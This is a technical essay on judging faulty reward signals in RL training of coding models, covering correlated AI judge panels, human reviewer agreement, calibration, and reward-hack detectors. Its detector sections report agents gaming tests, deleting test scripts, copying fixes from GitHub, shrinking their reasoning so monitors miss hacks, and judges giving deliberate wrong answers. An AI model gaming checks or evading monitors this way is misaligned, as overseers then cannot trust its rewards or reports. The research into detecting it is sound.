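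Both panels include models that newer ones have since replaced, so a team should measure the correlation among its own judges. Halving Kohli's correlation to 0.2 would make the nine-judge panel worth about 3.5 independent votes, which is an improvement but still far short of nine.

To make a panel more diverse, its judges probably have to get their evidence in different ways. For example, running a program on a new input may expose a bug that nine models all missed when reading the code. Adding people may also help, since Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth roughly twice as many votes as panels of models.

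### What a unanimous panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Chen that the average correlation between judges doesn't determine how often they are all wrong together. Raising one judge's likelihood ratio to the power of the number of effective votes is therefore unsafe, and the result can be far from the panel's true ratio.

Two hypothetical panels each have nine judges who are wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4, so each panel is worth about 2.1 effective votes. In the first panel, the judges all give the same verdict on 40% of cases and vote independently on the rest, so all nine are wrong on about 8% of cases. In the second, 38% of cases are hard, and each judge independently errs on 52% of those and never on the others, so all nine are wrong on only about 0.1% of cases. A team can therefore use the number of effective votes to tell that its panel is redundant,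 but it has to measure the likelihood ratio directly.

Published results offer a rough starting point. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them, so the odds that a unanimous answer was right were 10 to 1. If the judges had erred independently, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such questions, and the odds would have been roughly 5,000 to 1. Each question had three possible answers, so the observed odds imply a likelihood ratio of about 20 if the answers were equally common, though they weren't quite. Scarinci and colleagues' data gave a likelihood ratio of 19 for a simple majority. Neither study involved test suites, so a team without its own data could reasonably assume a likelihood ratio between 10 and 20.

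| Base rate | Posterior with a ratio of 10 | Posterior with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 29% |
| 7% | 43% | 60% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |

Under the losses assumed earlier, a team should change a program's reward only when the probability is above 75%. A unanimous panel would be enough evidence on its own at a base rate of 25%, but not at 2% or 7%. At 7%, it would still be enough to leave the program out of the update, which requires a probability of only 20%.

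To replace the assumed value with a measured one, the team needs suites it has classified as faulty or sound without using the panel. Suppose it has 100 faulty suites and 1,000 sound ones, and all five judges dispute 60 of the faulty and 20 of the sound. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 2%, or 30. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.1%, which would lower the ratio to about 19, and a cautious team should use the lower figure. When combining the panel's verdict with other signals, the team should treat it as one piece of evidence, because multiplying a separate ratio for each judge would count the information they share more than once.

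The team should also test the panel on programs from the current policy and repeat the test as training continues. Once the panel's verdicts affect rewards, training favors programs that all the judges wrongly accept, so the panel may detect fewer faults than it did at the start.

Requiring unanimity from a very large panel can make the rule useless. Scarinci and colleagues' counts suggest that all 4,612 of their unanimous verdicts supported the existing label. If so, a rule that required all 21 configurations to object would never have triggered an override. A smaller panel or a large majority would object more often, but the team would have to measure a separate likelihood ratio for each.

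Even if the panel never unanimously disputed any of the 1,000 sound suites, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, so the team could claim a ratio of only about 200. With 100 sound suites, it could claim only about 20. At a base rate of 2%, reaching 75% requires a ratio of 147. The team would then need about 735 sound suites with no unanimous false alarms before it could change a reward based on the panel's verdict alone.

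## Evidence from human reviewers

When a panel of models doesn't provide enough evidence to meet a team's threshold, the team can ask people to read the disputed program. The value of their verdict depends on how often they are right, which is hard to measure because the team seldom has a more reliable standard to compare them with. Researchers usually report how often reviewers agree with each other instead. Most of these figures come from preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers from a model.

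### How often people agree

Early work on training from human preferences reported that human reviewers agreed with each other between about 63% and 77% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), paid labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset of the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes the early OpenAI model InstructGPT, reported 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported the lowest figure, 63%, for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the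 crowdworkers they paid.

Newer agreement rates are not much higher, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference labeling, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs.

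Agreement was higher among programmers who could run the code. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experts ran every program in 470 comparisons and tried out the results before voting. They agreed 83.2% of the time.

Programmers hardly agree on questions of style. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta et al., 2026), 73 experts rated pairs of working Python programs that differed in, for example, how many comments they contained. Each of the 2,944 pairs received three ratings on a six-point scale. Two ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if raters had picked points at random. For pairs that differed in the number of comments, the average difference was 1.93.

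### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be high just because one verdict is common. If two reviewers examine the same 1,000 test suites and each disputes 20, with no overlap, they agree on 960 suites (96%) but disagree on every suite that either of them disputed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected when each reviewer gives verdicts at random but at their usual rates, then

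kappa = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

Here the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. If the reviewers had agreed on 15 of the 20 disputed suites, agreement would rise only to 99%, but kappa would rise to 0.74. *PairPref* (2026) gives an extreme example in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was 0.

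Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, and when reviewers rate on a scale, it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones.

In preference data, each answer wins about half the time, so chance agreement (C) is 50% and kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, which matches this formula. Kappa matters more for test suites, because faults are rare and chance agreement is therefore higher.

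### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose each question has one right answer out of two, every reviewer finds it with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = [1 + √(2A − 1)] ÷ 2

Agreement of 73% therefore implies an accuracy of about 84%. The equation has a second solution, 16%, because reviewers who are wrong about 84% of the time would agree just as often.

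The formula overstates accuracy when some questions are harder than others. In the most extreme case, everyone gets the easy questions right and guesses on the rest. Agreement of 73% then means that people guess on 54% of the questions and are right on 73% overall. If errors are independent and people never do worse than guessing, their true accuracy lies between 73% and the formula's estimate.

| Reviewers | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
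|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, researchers | 73% | 73% to 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, second group | 77.3% | 77% to 87% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, experts | 71.4% | 71% to 83% |
| *BigCodeArena*, programmers | 83.2% | 83% to 91% |

Some cases are harder than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that divided language models. People and models evidently struggle with some of the same cases, so human errors are not independent of model errors.

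For summaries, one result suggests the truth is nearer the upper figure. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, the majority vote of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. Majority voting would have raised agreement to 78% if labelers had erred independently and at the same rate on every question, but it doesn't help on questions where everyone guesses.

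Reviewers who all skip the same check will agree on wrong answers, and these shared errors can push accuracy below the whole range. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

Accuracy also combines how often a reviewer catches faulty suites with how often they approve sound ones, and an override rule has to treat these rates separately. When 2% of suites are faulty, a reviewer who approves every suite is 98% accurate but catches no faults.

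### The ceiling on a detector's score

Errors in the reviewers' labels limit how well a detector can score against those labels. If reviewers are 84% accurate, a perfect detector agrees with each reviewer only 84% of the time. A detector that is also 84% accurate scores about 73% if its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. A detector that repeats the reviewers' shared mistakes can score higher than a perfect detector.

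This problem is much worse when faults are rare. Suppose the team in the coding run treats the verdicts of such reviewers as the truth. The reviewers would dispute 168 of the 200 faulty suites and 1,568 of the 9,800 sound ones, so the team would count 1,736 faults. A perfect detector flags only the 200 faulty suites, so it would appear to have found 168 of the 1,736, or about 10%.

Random label errors do less damage in training because they tend to cancel out over many examples. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on the crowdworkers' choices, and it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. But a model also learns any mistake that most of its labelers share.

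*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* may leave its model far more room to improve than it suggests. The paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and, since its model scored 65.7%, attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases. But 71.4% is how often one expert agrees with another. The best possible model would match a single expert between 71% and 83% of the time, depending on how difficulty varies, and could match the majority of three experts up to 92% of the time. The stated bound is right only if every disagreement comes from a case where experts are equally likely to choose either answer.

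Claims that automatic methods have passed the ceiling of human agreement vary in quality. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, a person's choice matched those of the other annotators 67.0% of the time, and the best automatic method scored 67.4%. This supports the claim that the method predicts people's choices about as well as another person does, but it doesn't show that the method is more accurate than people. *TaP* reports that language models agree with each other on more than 90% of pairs, which is even weaker evidence of accuracy because models share many errors.

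Removing the difficult cases can also produce a high score. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of AI judges on cases where three annotators all agreed. This test helps find gross errors, but it provides little evidence about disputed suites, the ones a team needs help with.

A claim that a model outperforms human reviewers is sound when the correct answers don't come from those reviewers' votes. Bai and colleagues also tested their preference model on a separate set of comparisons with known intended answers. It scored 86%, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people. In three cases, however, the model was confidently wrong, preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

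### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because someone was careless, because the instructions were unclear, or because they want different things. A common statistical correction addresses only carelessness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that give each reviewer a reliability score, where a higher score means the reviewer is more likely to choose the better answer. These models assume that all reviewers share one underlying ranking of the answers, so they treat a reviewer with different values as unreliable.

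*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagreed in two collections of preference data. Not counting ties and slight preferences, annotators favored different answers on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per case.

| Cause | First collection | Second collection |
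|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect taste or an unclear request rather than annotators' mistakes. This classification is open to dispute, since the researchers' agreement with one another on the causes had a kappa of about 0.59. Taste probably matters less for test suites, because a program's length rarely affects whether it should pass.

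Better instructions can remove some disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Bai and colleagues found that an early version of their task asked people to provoke harmful answers but choose the least harmful one, which confused them and often led to errors.

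Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often annotators went against written principles. They had a language model, GPT-4o, judge which of two answers each of 21 principles favored. When at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other, human annotators chose the unfavored answer in 28.9% of cases in one safety dataset and 14.4% in another. This does not prove that the annotators were careless, because the principles came from a different project and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them.

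When people want different things, a vote shows only which view is more common. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must first decide whether they are estimating an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's. Training on majority votes can hide disagreement. One of Zhang and colleagues' reward models scored two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and still 1.22 points apart when they diverged.

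An override rule avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns what the designer intended, and reviewers with different tastes can still agree about that. But if two designers wanted different things, or neither considered the question, there is no single intent for reviewers to identify, even if they agree with each other. Someone with authority over the objective then has to decide, and the team shouldn't present that decision as a discovery about what the designers meant.

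### How many people a model panel can replace

Where opinions differ, a team may want to know the whole spread, and models can estimate it at low cost. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 language models' answers with human answers to questions about how short statements relate to each other. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and 100 people had answered each question.

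The main measure of a panel's accuracy is the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would estimate the spread of opinion equally well. Suppose 60% of people choose one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third. One person's vote has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54, and the average of m people's votes has an error of 0.54 ÷ m. A panel with an error of 0.18 is therefore as accurate as three randomly chosen people.

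By this measure, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. Adding similar models would barely help, since the projected limits are 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The researchers also calculated how many people would have equally varied errors and got 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5, but varied errors do not guarantee an accurate average. In a separate test, a different panel of 32 models judged whether online comments were toxic. That panel was worth only 1.5 people by accuracy and 2.8 by variety of errors.

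These numbers measure how well a panel reproduces human opinion, so they don't show that four people would find as many faulty suites as 32 models. But they are a reason to choose a small panel carefully. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less redundant but individually much weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the variety measure by 25% to 56%. A team should check its chosen panel on new cases, because a search through thousands of panels will find some that did well by luck.

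### What a unanimous verdict proves

Suppose three reviewers each give the right verdict on 80% of faulty suites and 80% of sound ones. One reviewer's objection has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. If their errors are independent, three objections together have a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the coding run, they would unanimously dispute about 102 of the 200 faulty suites and 78 of the 9,800 sound ones, so a unanimous objection would be right only 57% of the time. If 25% of the suites were faulty instead of 2%, it would be right 96% of the time.

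A split vote is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one. If two reviewers object and one approves, the approval cancels one objection and leaves a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as for a single reviewer. But all three reviewers would object to only 51% of the faulty suites, so requiring unanimity would miss the other 49%.

Reviewers given the same instructions may misread them in the same way. Suppose that on some suites all three reviewers give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that they judge the rest independently.

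| Share of suites with a shared verdict | Likelihood ratio | Posterior at 2% | Posterior at 7% | Posterior at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 57% | 83% | 96% |
| 10% | 20 | 29% | 60% | 87% |
| 25% | 10 | 18% | 44% | 78% |
| All | 4 | 8% | 23% | 57% |

If the three reviewers share a verdict on one suite in ten, the ratio falls by more than two-thirds, although the earlier formula still gives them 2.5 effective votes. At a base rate of 7%, a unanimous objection would then justify leaving a program out of the update but not changing its reward, because changing the reward requires a probability of 75% under the costs assumed earlier.

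Adding reviewers does not offset the effect of shared verdicts. With five reviewers and the same 10% of shared verdicts, the ratio for a unanimous objection is about 18, slightly lower than with three. Raising the accuracy of three reviewers from 80% to 90% increases the ratio from 20 to 68. A team would probably do better to give three people the time and tools to run the code than to ask two more people to read it.

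The same losses occur if reviewers see each other's answers and the second and third sometimes follow the first. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that increase may have come from correcting mistakes, and some from people giving way. A team can still use discussion to work out a repair, but it should record the individual verdicts first and count the later consensus as a single piece of evidence.

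### A review protocol

Reviewers should judge what the designer wanted, not which program they prefer. They might be asked, "Given the problem statement and the designer's notes, would she have wanted this program to pass?" In *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), two annotators judged explanations of misogynistic language. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.42 and 0.71 on whether an explanation was faithful, but only 0.29 to 0.33 on which explanation they preferred. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, so the evidence is slight, but it fits the near-random ratings that programmers gave on questions of style.

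The team should hide the test result, any detector's flag and the other reviewers' verdicts from each reviewer. A reviewer who knows that a detector flagged the suite may partly repeat the flag, and the team would then count the same evidence twice. Controlling the reading order also helps. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what a summary seemed to say before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities the labelers might otherwise have missed. Similarly, a reviewer could write down what the problem requires before opening the tests.

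Like the auditors who estimate the base rate, reviewers need the option to answer "cannot tell". Mokhova and colleagues left out a neutral option because people tend to default to it. That is reasonable in a study of preferences, but here the designer may have left no record of what she wanted. The team can measure how strong this answer is as evidence, as it would for any other answer. If reviewers say "cannot tell" for 20% of faulty suites and 10% of sound ones, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of a fault.

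Finally, whoever appoints the reviewers should mix suites with known verdicts into their work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an early version of this, in which the labeling company Scale mixed benchmark items with live ones and tracked each labeler's performance. The two kinds of item looked alike at first but became distinguishable as training changed the model's output, so a team should keep taking new planted cases from the current policy.

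Planted cases measure each reviewer's two error rates and can also reveal shared errors. If three reviewers are each 80% accurate and independent, they should all wrongly dispute about 2 of 300 sound suites. If they share a single verdict on one suite in ten and judge the rest independently, they should all wrongly dispute about 8. Even if they unanimously dispute none of the 300, their true rate of unanimous wrongful disputes could still be 1%. If they unanimously catch half of the faulty suites, they could then claim a likelihood ratio of only about 50.

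## Evidence from automated conflict detectors

Automated detectors can check all 80,000 programs from one pass through the coding run, which is too many for people to read. The team can then send flagged programs to reviewers or use the flags as evidence.

Most detectors look for reward hacking, which is not the same as a fault in the objective. Cheating points to a fault only when the program passes its tests, because it then earns reward for something the designer did not want. If the program fails, the tests have worked and there is nothing to override. A team should therefore measure a detector's error rates on programs that earned reward.

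| Detector | What it checks | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Whether a program also passes tests that do not affect its reward | Faults that neither set of tests covers |
| Trajectory classifier | Everything the policy wrote and did during the task | Hacks that resemble ordinary work |
| Reasoning monitor | The reasoning the policy writes before its answer | Hacks that the reasoning never mentions |
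| Log search | Telltale actions, such as opening the grader's files | Actions nobody thought to search for |
| Reward statistics | Jumps in reward, or many outputs with the same score | Rare hacks |

### How well detectors work on code

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also checked for edited test files and asked language models to judge each final program. People then reviewed the flagged programs.

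On the 145 problems with sound tests, three commercial agents produced nine programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Two were hacks, three used shortcuts that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that failed a single held-out test. The held-out tests also missed three shortcut programs from one agent, Claude Code. These tests came from the same suites as the visible tests, so they had some of the same gaps.

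Checking for edited files was even less useful as evidence about rewards. Google's agent deleted the test script in six runs, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself, but all six solutions were correct. It also altered the script once, but its program passed the original version.

The model judges did better, at least where the tests were sound. On nine of the 154 problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The results for GPT-5 as a judge of two agents' programs, reconstructed from the paper's counts, differ sharply between the two groups. (The paper gives the number of hacks as 12, but its counts for each judge add up only if there were 11.)

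| Tests | Hacks flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 of 4 | 1 of 286 |
| Faulty | 5 of 7 | 2 of 11 |

With sound tests, these counts give a likelihood ratio of 286, but four hacks are too few to support a ratio that high. Using the cautious end of each rate's 95% interval reduces it to about 21. With faulty tests, the ratio is only about 4. Gabor and colleagues consider most of GPT-5's mistakes on these problems debatable, because it is often unclear what counts as cheating when the tests reject correct work. They also did not review every unflagged program, so the judges may have missed more hacks than the table shows.

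Hacking can be evidence that the tests are wrong. The three agents hacked in 9 of their 27 runs on problems with faulty tests, but in only 5 of 435 runs on the others, a likelihood ratio of 29. On one faulty problem, the expected answer was an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an agent could hardly pass without copying it. If a policy cheats on a task it could normally solve, the team should check whether the tests reject honest solutions before penalizing the program. But the ratio of 29 is probably too high, because the researchers found two of the nine faulty problems while reviewing the agents' runs. Excluding those two could reduce it to about 12.

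Detection is harder when the hacks are more varied. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested language models on 517 trajectories covering 54 kinds of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Hacks that required understanding the task were much harder to detect than those visible in the form of the code. Newer models may do better.

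The likelihood ratio depends on the detector's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate. With a detection rate of 63%, the ratio would be 12.6 if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest trajectories, but only about 3 if it flagged 20%. However, Gupta and Joshi describe the 45% and 63% as macro-F1 scores, which combine missed hacks and false alarms into one number. A team can't recover the two rates from such a score, so it has to measure them itself.

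In the coding run, a detector could compare the eight programs for each task and look for one that differed from the rest. This comparison would no longer help once all eight used the same hack.

### Written reasoning under a wrong reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested such monitors on three models trained on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a deliberately wrong one. In the coding task, the wrong reward went to programs that passed some but not all of ten tests. In the second task, it went to answers that exceeded a word limit, and in the third, to judgments that favored Gemini's responses over equally good ones from Claude.

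Models trained on the wrong reward hacked in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct one. The monitor received the designer's intent, the question and the written reasoning, but flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, some answers were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

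A stronger monitor caught more hacks on the length and coding tasks, where the reasoning sometimes included a list of topics or a draft program. It did not catch more on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

The absence of a flag from such a monitor is therefore almost no evidence that a reward is right. If the monitor flags 18% of hacks and 1% of honest outputs, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 82 ÷ 99, or 0.83, which lowers a 7% probability of a wrong reward only to about 6%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the same 7% to about 58%. The 1% is an assumption, but most of the monitor's errors were missed hacks.

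The experiment is more extreme than a typical faulty test suite. In the coding task, the wrong reward gave nothing to programs that passed all the tests, whereas a suite with gaps usually rewards correct programs too. Detection also stayed low as hacking increased, which does not prove that the reasoning was more informative beforehand. The best evidence that it became less informative comes from the coding runs in which the reasoning shrank to a few words.

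Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to make the policy's reasoning mention what the reward favors:

1. During an initial training run, save outputs and their rewards every ten steps.
2. Give another model the examples whose rewards varied most, and ask it for eight descriptions of what the reward favors.
3. Keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt.
4. Train again from the start, adding the description to the prompt for half of the outputs. The policy learns from all of them as if the description had not been there.

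This raised the share of hacks that the monitor flagged from 18% to 85%, but it requires a second training run and increased false alarms, especially on the judging task. For an override, the description may be more useful than the improved monitoring. One correct description from the coding task was that the reward favored programs that would fail at least one valid test, and a designer could immediately say whether she had wanted that. But the method describes the reward as a whole, so it would probably miss 200 bad test suites among 10,000.

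### Searching logs and reward statistics

Log searches examine what a policy did, regardless of its stated reasoning. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents in 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Every one to three days, they searched the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of trouble, such as access to a grader's files or downloads from code-hosting sites. They also rebuilt the work submitted in each environment's three highest-scoring sessions. After confirming each finding in the raw logs, they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

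One search showed that a hack can reappear after a repair. Some coding tasks had included the solution in the project's version history, so the researchers removed the solution from the history. In 24 of 66 later sessions, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Reward statistics can expose a fault without searching for a particular action. In a task to build an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), 53 of 225 sessions had exactly the same score. A program could earn that score by printing "error" for every input, and the score was 75% of the best honest result. A cluster like this is strong evidence because a reviewer can reproduce it and trace it to the scoring rule.

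A jump in average reward is harder to interpret because successful learning also raises rewards, so it is more useful alongside a trusted measure of quality. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that rewarded answers for matching the policy's own majority vote. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

Zarov and colleagues warn that their safeguards sometimes blocked honest programs, and they recommend treating flags raised while a program runs as information only. They count repairs and affected environments, not missed hacks or false alarms, so their audit gives no likelihood ratio for any of the searches.

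### Turning a score into a probability

A detector often gives a score such as 80%. The team can compare that score with a 75% threshold only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% really are faulty. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, according to *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026).

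A reliability diagram shows whether the detector is calibrated. The team takes suites that people have classified as faulty or sound, groups them by the detector's score, and plots the share of faulty suites in each group against the group's average score. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the detector is overconfident.

Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

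expected calibration error = sum of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |average score − share faulty|

Suppose the team knew the truth about all 10,000 suites in the coding run.

| Suites | Average score | Faulty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 0.5% | 56 (0.6%) | 0.1 |
| 250 | 20% | 50 (20%) | 0 |
| 100 | 80% | 50 (50%) | 30 |
| 50 | 95% | 44 (88%) | 7 |

The group of 100 suites with an average score of 80% is above the 75% threshold, but half of its suites are sound. The threshold assumes that overriding a sound suite does three times as much harm as leaving a flawed one in place, so overriding all 100 causes 150 units of harm and prevents 50. The expected calibration error is still only about 0.4 percentage points because it is averaged over all suites, and 96% of them have scores near zero, where the detector is almost always right.

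A random audit would probably not reveal the problem either. A sample of 1,000 suites would include about ten from this group. If five of them were faulty, the 95% interval would run from 19% to 81%, so the team could not rule out that the score of 80% was correct. If the team checked all 100 suites in the group and found 50 faulty, the interval would narrow to between 40% and 60%. The team should therefore check more cases with scores near each threshold and report the calibration gap there separately.

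Two common methods correct scores after the detector has produced them. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with observed frequencies, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If two neighboring groups of equal size had fault rates of 40% for the lower scores and 30% for the higher scores, the method would merge them and give both 35%. In the table, the rates already rise with the score, so it would just change 80% to 50%. Isotonic regression works well with plenty of data, but a group with few cases can get a badly wrong probability.

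Temperature scaling needs less data because it adjusts only one number, the temperature T. It converts each score to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability. Using cases with known answers, the team chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability assigned to what happened). A T above 1 moves every score toward 50%.

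A single temperature can't correct the detector in the table. A temperature of 1.5 would change 95% to the correct 88%, but it would lower 80% only to 72% and raise an accurate 20% to 28%. It would also raise the scores of the 9,600 low-scoring suites from 0.5% to almost 3%. Because those suites dominate the average, the best-fitting temperature would be close to 1 and leave the error at 80% almost unchanged.

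If the detector is a language model, the team can also train it to state accurate probabilities. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an honest probability. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a judge that is right with probability p and states confidence c has an expected penalty of

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

The derivative with respect to c is 2(c − p), so the penalty is lowest when c equals p. But used alone, this penalty can reward deliberate mistakes. A judge that gives a deliberately wrong verdict with almost no confidence has a penalty near zero, while an honest verdict with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to do this on real datasets when rewards are poorly designed. Adding one point for a correct verdict removes the incentive in this example, because the honest judge's expected score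 is then 0.49 and the dishonest judge's is about zero.

### Recalibrating as the policy improves

A detector that is well calibrated at the start of training may not stay that way. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% with stronger models. If its false-alarm rate were a constant 5%, the likelihood ratio of a rejection would fall from 13.6 to 3.4. If 7% of programs were wrong, the probability that a rejected program was wrong would then fall from 51% to 20%.

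The false alarm rate may also vary with task difficulty. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. A flag on a hard task could therefore be very weak evidence of a conflict, even if the detector is accurate on average.

These figures suggest a way to plan recalibration. If only the detection rate changes, a fall from 68% to 17% divides the odds that a flagged program is wrong by 4. Suppose the team overrides only at 80% or above (odds of 4 to 1), to leave a margin over its 75% threshold (3 to 1). The odds can then shrink by a factor of 4/3 before the weakest overrides fall below the threshold. If the decline is steady in proportional terms, the number of intervals between calibrations is

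ln(total decline) ÷ ln(tolerable decline) = ln(4) ÷ ln(4/3) = 4.8

The team should therefore divide the run into five equal intervals and recalibrate at the start of each, which means every 80 steps in a 400-step run. If its threshold for overriding were 90%, two intervals would be enough. Each recalibration needs fresh outputs from the current policy, judged by people or another trusted source. If these included 100 programs known to be wrong each time, a fall in the detection rate from 68% to 51% would be about two and a half standard errors, which is enough to notice.

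This schedule is only a starting point. The verifier's figures come from comparing different models outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi say nobody has directly measured how such errors change during reinforcement learning. The decline may also be sudden. They cite runs in which a policy settled, within about 170 steps, on empty answers that its judge accepted. The team should recalibrate early if the share of flagged programs changes sharply or many outputs begin to look alike. A fall in flags could mean the policy is cheating less or has learned to avoid the detector.

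### A working rule for replacing an objective

One training method already uses a numerical threshold to decide when to revise its objective. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trained agents on multi-step tasks, such as collecting coffee and taking it to an office. A reward machine tracks which steps the agent has completed and assigns rewards accordingly. The agent has to learn this machine from unreliable sensors, so the machine may be wrong.

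At the end of each episode, when it is certain whether the agent reached the goal, failed or ran out of time, the method compares the machine's prediction with the outcome. The error is −ln(probability the machine gave to the actual outcome). When the average error since the last revision exceeds 0.6, the method learns a new machine. For example, if the machine gave the actual outcomes of five episodes probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50%, 20% and 60%, the average error would be 0.605, just above the threshold, and the 20% episode would account for more than half of the total error.

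Two safeguards prevent hasty changes. After each revision, a warm-up period requires a minimum number of episodes before another revision. The method also keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better on a combination of simplicity and fit to past episodes. The researchers credit this comparison for the fact that performance in one task hardly changed when they varied the threshold from 0 to 2.

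The method usually performed about as well as a correct machine written by hand, even when sensors were wrong 20% of the time, although it did poorly on longer tasks. A simpler version treated a sensor reading as true only if its probability exceeded a cutoff. With these sensors, a 70% cutoff worked, but a 90% cutoff rejected every reading, so the agent learned nothing. A team could make the same mistake by requiring 90% confidence from a detector whose calibrated scores never go above 80%.

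The method can also count the same evidence more than once. In one example, an agent stayed in the same place and received the same reading three times. Its confidence that it had found the coffee rose from 65% to 96%, although it had learned nothing new. Repeated flags from one detector on similar programs could mislead a training team in the same way.

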